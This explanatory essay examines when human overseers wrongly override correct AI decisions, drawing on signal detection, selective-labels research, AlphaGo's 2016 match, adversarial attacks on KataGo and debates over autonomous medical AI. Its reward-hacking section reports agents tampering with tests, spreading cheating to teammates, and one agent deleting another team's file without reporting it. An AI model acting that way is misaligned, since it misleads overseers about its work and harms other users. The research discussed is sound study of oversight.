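# When Human Overseers Wrongly Correct an AI That Was Right

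## What is a wrong correction, and how can anyone tell?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system by people who usually have the authority to change what it does. This is close to the definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). A radiologist oversees an AI when checking its reading of a scan, and a safety driver does so when taking the wheel from a self-driving car. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The people in charge must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output, or halt the system with a stop button.

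Human oversight is meant to catch an AI's mistakes, but an overseer who can replace a bad choice can also replace a good one. Sterz and colleagues identify both failures, letting erroneous outputs through and overriding outputs that were accurate or fair. For a long time, most of the worry was about faulty machines and people who trusted them too much. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, argues that as the systems improve, the harder question is what happens when the AI is right and the human disagrees.

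An *overseer* is a person or program with the power to stop, replace or reject what an AI does. An *override* occurs when an overseer replaces or rejects an AI's action or recommendation. A *wrong correction* is an override of an action that was better than what replaced it, and a *miss* is a bad action that the overseer lets through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets the highest standard for oversight as reducing both the risks that come from the AI and those that human intervention introduces.

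### Four cases

The AI's choice is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or overrides it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider an AI that is right in 70 percent of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose its overseer accepts 70 of every 100 choices but cannot tell right ones from wrong ones, and so accepts 70 percent of each.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer overrides | Total |
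|---|---|---|---|
| AI's choice was right | 49 (correct acceptances) | 21 (wrong corrections) | 70 |
| AI's choice was wrong | 21 (misses) | 9 (correct overrides) | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The final decision is right in 49 + 9 = 58 cases, while the AI alone would have been right in 70. The overseer fixed nine errors and introduced 21, for a net loss of 12 correct decisions. In any table of this form, the overseer's effect on the number of correct decisions is the number of correct overrides minus the number of wrong corrections. Misses don't affect this difference, since the AI would have made those errors anyway. They count against the overseer only in comparison with a better overseer.

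Neither the number of overrides nor the final accuracy alone shows how many corrections were wrong. If the AI was right on 70 of 100 choices, thirty overrides would have raised accuracy to 100 percent if they all fell on wrong choices, or cut it to 40 percent if they all fell on right ones. With the same AI, an overseer who accepts only 30 choices, all of them right, ends at 60 percent after making 40 wrong corrections. An overseer who accepts 90 choices and overrides ten right ones also ends at 60 percent, after making ten wrong corrections.

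As the AI improves, there is less left to repair. When it is right 90 times in 100, only ten overrides can possibly be correct, so an overseer who makes more than 20 is certain to lower the accuracy, however skilled. (All this holds for yes-or-no decisions. Where there are many options, an overseer can spot a bad action and still put a worse one in its place, and that is a wrong correction too.)

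Which cell a case falls into depends on the overseer's sensitivity and response bias, a distinction that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, take from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can detect errors. Response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error, given the same apparent evidence. Below, the *intervention threshold* stands for response bias. It is the probability that an action is bad above which the overseer steps in. Lowering it produces fewer misses and more wrong corrections, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each does.

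*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that overseers can catch nearly every error and still reject many correct answers. Five language models judged another assistant's restaurant recommendations, each of which either was correct or broke exactly one of the user's criteria. The models could always see the review that revealed any breach. Pooled across the five, they caught at least 99 percent of the errors. But the most suspicious model also rejected 58 percent of the correct recommendations, and that figure rose to 96 percent as the assistant described its own checking in more detail. Two models' rejection rates barely changed. An audit that counted only caught errors would have missed the wrong rejections.

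*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept automated advice even when it is wrong, which produces misses. *Algorithm aversion* is their tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even when it is known to be more accurate, which produces wrong corrections. Article 14 mentions only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias may therefore push overseers into overcorrecting. According to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament's version of the article added that humans should not interfere where this would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, but that clause is not in the law now in force.

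### What "better" has to mean

To use the table, somebody has to know which choices were right. That requires a standard for "right" and "better," and the obvious candidates are poor.

Organisations train and grade AI systems on whatever they have recorded, which may differ from what they care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) reviews several ways this goes wrong. In a case of "label choice bias", a badly chosen prediction target led to racial disparities in access to health resources. In "omitted payoffs bias", decision-makers care about things that the predicted outcome only partly reflects. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may accept a slightly higher chance of a missed court date to spare the defendant weeks in jail. If the algorithm's score covers only missed court dates, the release looks like an error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention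 Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an evaluation that counts the harm of detention itself as well as the harm of what the defendant later does, and by that measure the judge may well be right. Whether a correction was wrong therefore has to be judged by the overseer's real goals.

People sometimes dispute those goals. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose maker promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system then selects 30 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men, a ratio of 75 percent. An overseer may still judge the process fair, and EU non-discrimination law relies less on such statistics than on context. In such a case, there may be no agreed answer to whether an override was a wrong correction.

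Hindsight is the other poor standard. Suppose an AI proposes a treatment that works for 90 patients in 100, and a doctor substitutes one that works for 80. The patient recovers. The override was still a wrong correction, because over a thousand such patients the habit would cost about a hundred recoveries. If *a* is the AI's action, *b* the overseer's replacement, *U* the value of the result by the overseer's goals and *I* the information available at the time, an override is a wrong correction when

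E[*U*(*a*) | *I*] > E[*U*(*b*) | *I*],

that is, when the AI's action had the higher expected value on what was then known.

The known information, *I*, is best read as everything the doctor and the AI knew between them. The doctor may have noticed how ill the patient looks, which appears nowhere in the AI's data, and the AI may have found a pattern that no doctor could see. An overseer can therefore make a wrong correction without being at fault, because the AI's reason never reached them.

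*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also builds on expected value. It compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and measures separately how much they lose by relying on the AI too much or too little and how much they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad. The overseer in the table above could not tell good advice from bad, and so would have done best to accept everything. Overriding the AI anyway lost 12 decisions. The other 30 lost decisions were the AI's own errors, which a sharper overseer could have caught only if the cases contained some sign of them.

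Overseers are especially likely to wrongly correct *benign novelty*, which is behaviour that is unfamiliar to them but serves their goals at least as well as the familiar choice. Article 14 asks them to look out for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", without separating unusual behaviour from malfunctions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person monitoring an AI agent needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones. Without that signal, overseers treat unfamiliarity as evidence of error.

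### Overriding advice, ignoring it, and never reading it

Studies often count every final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation as an override. But the overseer may have read the recommendation and rejected it, seen it and ignored it, or never opened the window showing it. Only the first is an override, and all three can look the same in the records.

Counting every disagreement with an algorithm as an override is misleading. In the bail experiment in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 24.5 percent of cases when the judge saw it and 30.1 percent when the judge did not. Since the judge could not have been overriding unseen advice, much of the disagreement in the cases where the judge saw the recommendation may also be ordinary difference of opinion that the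 advice failed to remove.

Some laboratory studies get around this by asking people to decide once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice. If someone's first answer was wrong and they keep it after seeing correct advice, they have plainly rejected the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this design reveals nothing about reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to their first answer because they have already given it, and that many workplaces never ask people to decide before they see the advice.

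### The outcome nobody sees

To count wrong corrections, we need to know what would have happened if the overseer had not stepped in, but the override usually prevents anyone from observing that outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. The observed outcomes therefore depend on the decisions being studied and are not a random sample.

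*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the problem as D'Amour met it while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers approved an applicant the AI would have refused. But when officers refused an applicant the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. If there were 20 such refusals, the AI might have made 20 more errors than the officers on those cases or 20 fewer, and the data would fit either.

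Guessing the missing outcomes from similar applicants is risky, because the officers may have seen something that wasn't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the same problem, but without further assumptions it can give only a range rather than a single number.

Wrong corrections are harder to notice than missed errors. When an overseer misses an AI's error, people can see the result and complain. But if the overseer wrongly refuses a loan or abandons a plan the AI recommended, no one sees how it would have gone, and the replacement may turn out tolerably well. An organisation that learns only from visible failures will therefore tend to conclude that it should have intervened more. Some tasks at least partly avoid this problem. For example, a biopsy can settle what a scan showed, whichever reading the doctor preferred,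 provided someone orders one.

Researchers have four main ways round the problem.

Engineers can check an individual override by simulating what would have happened without it. They reconstruct the situation at the moment of the override and let the AI's action continue, as developers of self-driving cars do after a driver takes over. The result is only as accurate as the simulator, and other people's reactions are usually the hardest part to simulate.

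One way to tell whether a correction was wrong is to have an independent evaluator compare the AI's choice with the human's replacement. In chess or Go, a game engine stronger than both the AI and the human can rate both moves, including the one that wasn't played, without needing the game's outcome. Few activities outside games have such an evaluator, and one that resembles the AI may have the same blind spots.

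Ben-Michael and colleagues randomized whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in each hearing. Random assignment makes it possible to compare wrong refusals with and without advice, even when nobody knows how the refused people would have behaved. Suppose 2,000 loan applicants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000. Officers working alone refuse 300, and 50 of those they approve default. Officers with AI advice refuse 250, and 60 of those they approve default. Let *T* be the unknown number in each group who would have defaulted if everyone had received a loan. The officers working alone must have refused *T* − 50 of these people, so they wrongly refused 300 − (*T* − 50) = 350 − *T* applicants who would have repaid. With advice, the figure is 250 − (*T* − 60) = 310 − *T*. Apart from chance variation, *T* is the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one figure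 from the other. The advice therefore prevented 40 wrong refusals but led to ten more defaults.

The calculation assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the officer's decision. It also measures the effect of giving advice, while the experiment gives only a range for the AI acting alone. Testing overrides directly would mean randomly choosing which ones take effect, which a warehouse might agree to but an intensive care unit hardly could.

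**Natural experiments.** Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference to compare an algorithm with harsher judges. Outcomes are known for most of a lenient judge's defendants because most were released. A researcher can let the algorithm pick more people to detain from among those released, until it is as strict as a harsher judge, and then compare failures among the defendants each would release. This exposes no one to new risk, but it requires near-random assignment and can't assess defendants whom every judge detains.

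### One event, two names

The research literature uses opposite names for the same error because a "positive" is whatever a test is designed to detect, and different fields test for different things.

Rejecting a correct answer is called a false negative in research on training but a false positive in research on alarms and interventions. In training, the positive result is a correct answer. A *verifier* is a program or model that marks the AI's answers right or wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call it a false negative when the verifier rejects a correct answer, for instance because the AI wrote "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2". In research on alarms and interventions, the positive result is a fault. Chen and colleagues therefore count rejection as the positive result, so rejecting a correct recommendation is a false positive, or false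 alarm.

| What happened | Research on training | Research on alarms and interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer or verifier rejects a good action (wrong correction) | False negative | False positive |
| Overseer or verifier accepts a bad action (miss) | False positive | False negative |

The mix-up can reverse the meaning of a result. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker of mathematics answers had 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives, meaning that it rejected about one right answer in ten and accepted no wrong ones. A reader who takes "positive" to mean that an error was flagged, as with a smoke detector, would think the checker missed about one wrong answer in ten and never rejected a right one.

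## Why do experts take a better move for a mistake?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind had built to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. In game two it played a good move that looked like a mistake, and in game four it played moves that were as bad as they looked. Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member and strong amateur, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, but nobody had the power to overrule it. Suppose a top professional who wanted AlphaGo to win had sat in Huang's chair with a veto. What could that overseer have known when each of these moves was played?

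### Move 37 of game two

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which was conventionally thought to give the opponent too much territory along the edge. Commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake, and Lee took unusually long to reply. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

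A program can rate a move as very unlikely for a human and still choose it, because it learns what people play and what works in different stages of training. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate people, using about 30 million moves from the games of strong players on an online server. It then had AlphaGo play huge numbers of games against versions of itself and adjusted it to favor whatever won.

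AlphaGo won the game, but that alone doesn't prove that move 37 was good. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the match, called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. Better evidence comes from professionals who reviewed AlphaGo's odd moves in that game and came to see a deliberate strategy in what had first looked like mistakes.

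Move 167 of the same game shows one way experts go wrong. It seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. But AlphaGo's designers had built it to maximise its probability of winning, whatever the margin. It chooses a 1½-point win with 99 percent probability over a 20-point win with 80 percent probability. Human players watch the points because a big lead is usually a safe one. Commentators who marked AlphaGo down for giving up points were therefore judging it by its margin, which is only a proxy for its probability of winning.

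### After move 78 of game four

By game four AlphaGo led three games to none, and commentators had begun to think Lee's position in this game was hopeless too. Then, with move 78, Lee wedged a stone into the centre of the board. Gu Li, another top professional, had not foreseen it. Google gave the move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as AlphaGo's move 37.

AlphaGo answered badly at move 79. Demis Hassabis, who led the DeepMind team, wrote on Twitter that the program "thought" it was doing well until move 87. WGBH's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) records that he meant the output of AlphaGo's value network, which estimates its chance of winning. That estimate was about 70 percent at move 79 and plunged at move 87. From then until move 101, AlphaGo played a string of very bad moves. According to the news report *Alphago deepmind go match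 4 result*, commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or the kind of strange strategy that had worked earlier in the week.

AlphaGo most likely missed Lee's move because it examined promising sequences of moves and spent little effort on unlikely ones, so it could overlook a strong reply that it considered improbable. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that Hassabis told BBC radio AlphaGo had given Lee's move an extremely small probability. It also describes strange moves that AlphaGo made late in the game, when it estimated that it was behind. These moves seemed to test Lee, and they lost points. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning will play this way when sound moves lead to a narrow but certain loss, because a bad move might provoke a blunder.

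### What the overseer could have known

Move 37 would have looked wrong to the imaginary overseer's trained eye. The reasons to allow it were AlphaGo's own preference for the move and its record of five wins in five games against the European champion, Fan Hui, and one against Lee the day before. At move 79 the case for trusting the program was even stronger. It had beaten Lee three times, and it estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent. An overseer who had learned from move 37 to trust the program would have let move 79 through and missed a real mistake.

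The overseer might have noticed one difference between the games in time. AlphaGo made the surprising move in game two, but in game four it was replying to a surprising move by Lee, in a position it had treated as hardly worth considering. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lee told reporters that the machine responded badly to an unexpected move. An overseer who could see AlphaGo's predictions of Lee's moves would have had a warning at move 78, before the error. It is hard to say from one game how reliable this warning is, because this report has no count of how often AlphaGo answered equally improbable moves well.

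By move 87 the evidence was much stronger, because the program's own estimate had collapsed and no longer supported its odd moves. An Younggil put the final losing move as late as 105, which suggests that a veto between those two moves could still have mattered.

The overseer would also have needed a better move. At move 37 that would have seemed easy, since any professional could name a few normal moves. AlphaGo might have won with one of them, and nobody would have known that the veto had led to a worse move. At move 79 the overseer would have had to find the right reply to a move that had surprised Gu Li.

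### Strong programs with simple weaknesses

KataGo, a later and freely available program that also plays far above human level, has a weakness that people can learn to exploit, so the immaturity of a 2016 program may not fully explain game four.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program found a strategy called the cyclic attack, in which it lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't recognize the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million times per move. The research team's Go expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat various superhuman programs.

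KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training, which helped somewhat. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that when researchers retrained the attacker against the improved versions, a new cyclic attack won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from that attack too, another variant won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 searches per move. These rates are lower than against the undefended program, so the training made the attack harder, but it did not remove the weakness, even though humans can easily handle these positions correctly.

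A person who knows about the cyclic attack would therefore be right to overrule KataGo when a ring is in danger, even though that person would lose almost every ordinary game against it. Such positions are rare unless somebody sets out to create them, so they barely affect the program's average strength. An overseer who knows only that average cannot tell which moves to distrust. How strange a move looks doesn't help much either, since a program can lose its ring while playing normal moves elsewhere on the board.

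### How much does unfamiliarity tell an overseer?

Strange moves may still be worse than ordinary ones on average. The question is by how much. Suppose that 2 percent of an AI's actions are bad, that 60 percent of the bad ones look unfamiliar to the overseer, and that 10 percent of the good ones do. Of 10,000 actions:

| | Looks unfamiliar | Looks familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | 120 | 80 | 200 |
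| Good action | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |

An unfamiliar action is bad in 120 cases out of 1,100, or about 11 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

P(bad | unfamiliar) = (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.11.

The overseer is right to feel some alarm, because 11 percent of unfamiliar actions are bad, compared with only 0.9 percent of familiar ones. But if the overseer vetoed every unfamiliar action, 980 of the 1,100 vetoes would fall on good actions, and 80 bad actions would still get through because they looked normal. Some of the 980 vetoes would do no harm, because the replacement would be just as good. Where a bad action could be disastrous, an 11 percent chance of one may still be ample reason to step in.

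In this example, most bad actions look strange, but far fewer than half of strange actions are bad. An expert who has seen many blunders, nearly all of them odd-looking, can easily conclude that most odd moves are blunders, particularly if most of the odd moves that expert has seen came from weak players. Among beginners, a strange move usually is a mistake, so the habit of correcting it serves a teacher well. With a player stronger than the teacher, the same habit leads the teacher to correct good moves.

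The beginner and AlphaGo differ in their base rate, the share of all actions that are bad. With the 60 and 10 percent above, bad actions are six times as likely as good ones to look unfamiliar, so an unfamiliar action is more likely to be bad than good once the base rate passes one in seven, or about 14 percent.

### When the strange strategy is a cheat

The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can't fake a victory. Most work has no such rules. An AI agent asked to make software pass its tests can write good code or tamper with the tests, and either may earn full marks. Tampering with the tests is an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of achieving the task's purpose.

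If an AI can fool the scorer, a high score is not much evidence that a strategy is good, because both brilliant strategies and cheating can produce one. This matters for move 37, which people often cite as a reason to trust strange strategies that score well. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model appear able to do a difficult task when it has instead exploited the task or its surroundings.

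Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for more models, up to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

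Suppose again, purely for illustration, that 60 percent of cheating runs and 10 percent of honest ones look unfamiliar to an overseer. The same odd-looking run then means very different things depending on the model:

| Model | Runs with cheating (Gray Swan) | Chance that an unfamiliar run is a cheat | Chance that a familiar run is a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 20% | 2% |
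| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 34% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 86% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 91% | 43% |

An overseer who treats strange behaviour as cheating will be wrong about 19 times in 20 with the model at the top, but nearly always right with the one at the bottom. With the bottom model, the greater danger is trusting the runs that look normal.

These base rates are rough. Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent. On the same assumptions, that range alone would put the chance that an unfamiliar run is a cheat between 7 and 34 percent. An overseer also can't assume that Gray Swan's figures apply to a workplace, where the opportunities to cheat may be fewer or more tempting.

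A model's cheating rate also depends on the agents around it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Under the assumptions used above, an unfamiliar action would be a cheat 11 percent of the time if the agent had no cheating neighbour and 82 percent of the time if it had one. An overseer who had correctly learned to trust a model working alone could therefore be badly wrong about the same model in a team.

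Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, either. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34 percent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. An overseer who relies on unfamiliarity to spot tricks may also stop noticing one that has spread through a team, because it no longer looks unusual after fifty sightings.

### Why the arithmetic is hard to follow

Expert judgement relies heavily on recognition, and most Go players form their style by imitating the best players of their time. A good move looks good to them because it resembles other good moves. Recognition sometimes beats calculation. In game five, AlphaGo seems to have missed a tactic called the tombstone squeeze, which human players learn by heart but which takes a long sequence of moves to work out from scratch. Recognition is much less useful when a move resembles nothing the expert has studied.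 The expert then feels that something is off, but can't tell from that feeling whether they know why the move fails or have just never seen one like it.

Experiments on how people treat algorithms help explain how overseers respond to that feeling. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, judging from their applications. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data and was more accurate on average. Before the main task, participants saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, how a human's had, both, or neither, depending on their group. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's.

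Participants who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. When asked why, they tended to say that people were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptional cases. Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, since an error is evidence. It was a bias here because participants also had evidence that the human was worse and still chose the human, to their own disadvantage.

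Game four was the sort of public error that might do this to an overseer, even though AlphaGo had still won eight of its nine formal games against professionals. In game five an early move again looked like a mistake, though Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says it could have been a creative and effective new move. Hassabis said the program had made a bad mistake early in that game. AlphaGo then recovered with play that one commentator found unusual but subtly impressive, and won. An overseer who decided after game four to veto any odd move might have prevented the mistake, but would probably also have vetoed part of the recovery.

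Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They had people make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. On average, those who believed it came from an algorithm moved their estimates 45 percent of the way towards the advice, while the others moved theirs 30 percent. People also relied more on advice they believed came from an algorithm when they forecast how songwould do in the charts and how attractive one person would find another.

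The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in Logg, Minson and Moore's experiments generally had no chance to see the algorithm fail, while the aversion in the earlier study appeared after people had seen an algorithm perform. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. It was also weaker among experts: professional forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. An overseer with a veto is typically an expert, compares the AI's choice with their own, and has seen the AI make mistakes. On this evidence, all three would make the overseer more averse to the AI's advice. A new user with no expertise may well accept too much of it.

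Neither study tests whether people dislike novelty itself, since a forecast of a song's chart position isn't an especially strange idea. The best evidence on that question comes from science funding. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a medical school and randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, producing 2,130 reviews. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier research. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Sympathetic reviewers couldn't be chosen for particular proposals, and reviewers didn't know whose proposals they were reading, so reviewer selection and applicants' reputations can't easily explain the result. Unlike doctors, the reviewers also had no legal liability to fear for backing an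 odd idea.

The experiment can't show that the reviewers were wrong. Novel research may fail more often, in which case Bayes' rule would justify some penalty, and we can't tell from the scores whether the penalty was too large. The reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws there, which suggests that their expertise affected their scores. If AI overseers behave the same way, the specialists best able to catch a real error will also be the harshest judges of a sound but unfamiliar action.

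## What do overrides cost in medicine?

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it will also be better than doctors and AI together. A doctor who stays involved to catch the AI's errors would then introduce more errors than they fix. They expect AI to be ready to work without a doctor in some clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

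Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI gets 90 diagnoses in 100 right. Let *w* be the share of its wrong diagnoses that the doctor overrides, and *r* the share of its right ones. Even if the doctor always finds the right diagnosis when the AI has missed it, overriding gains 10*w* correct diagnoses and loses 90*r*. The doctor helps only if

10*w* > 90*r*, or *w* > 9*r*,

so the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong diagnosis as a right one. With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, 2.3 times as likely would do. With one that is right 99 percent of the time, the doctor would have to be 99 times as likely.

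A doctor who is worse than the AI on average might still improve its results by overruling it only in certain cases. Someone much weaker than the Go program KataGo can improve its play by stepping in only when a ring of its stones is in danger, and a doctor may know of a similar weakness in a diagnostic AI. The essay therefore needs evidence both that AI alone does better than doctors and that doctors can't tell well enough when to overrule it.

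### Is AI alone better than doctors?

A review of studies published since January 2024 concluded that language models rival or beat doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. In one study, Google's medical chatbot AMIE and human doctors each interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Physicians who judged the interviews rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97 percent of the time, and the doctors 50 percent. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 percent of cases and primary care doctors in 37 percent. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of those cases.

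Some of these comparisons were unfair to the doctors. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did on 56 hard cases, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. On the other hand, many studies tested models that are now outdated, and did so without instructions tailored to the task.

The paper acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. It also cites a few recent studies in which doctors alone matched or beat AI, for instance on cases with unusual features. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, and accepts that surgery and childbirth still need human hands.

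Co-author Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, so the paper's choice of studies deserves a close look. The paper dismisses a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable if the question is how good AI is now. But the paper's main evidence that people make AI perform worse is a meta-analysis of even older experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The co-authors could reply that those experiments still apply because people change more slowly than software.

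The main professional bodies take the opposite position. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight and reject it as an autonomous decision-maker. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) likewise recommended that AI should not replace physicians' decisions. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) summarises the college's newer position paper, which holds that AI cannot be accountable to patients or appreciate their values over time, and warns that overreliance could erode doctors' skills. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). These bodies also have an interest, since they represent the doctors whose work is in question.

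Much of this is compatible with the essay's claim about accuracy. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians who helped run an early trial of doctors with a chatbot, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that they still want a human clinician to be accountable for treatment decisions, because somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome. Suppose an AI recommends the chemotherapy with the best survival rate, and the doctor chooses a milder drug instead because the patient is a violinist who would rather risk a shorter life than lose the feeling in their fingers. That override isn't a wrong correction, even if a grader following a guideline would mark it as one. But this defence covers only choices that depend on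 what the patient wants, so it doesn't justify replacing a correct diagnosis with an incorrect one.

Another objection, from the physician Robert Wachter, is that someone has to gather the facts before an AI can reason about them. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written case summary. In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms. One changed "the worst headache" of a patient's life to a "bad headache," which a real sufferer would be unlikely to do. They also point to AMIE's strong results at interviewing.

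A better diagnosis may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where support from a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, not on its own. Still, if overrides raise or lower diagnostic scores by a few points, patients' health may change little or not at all.

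### What happens when a person has the last word

The essay's second claim is based mainly on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

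| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, people performed better with AI than without it. Their involvement improved on the AI's performance alone where they were already better than the AI, and reduced it where they were worse.

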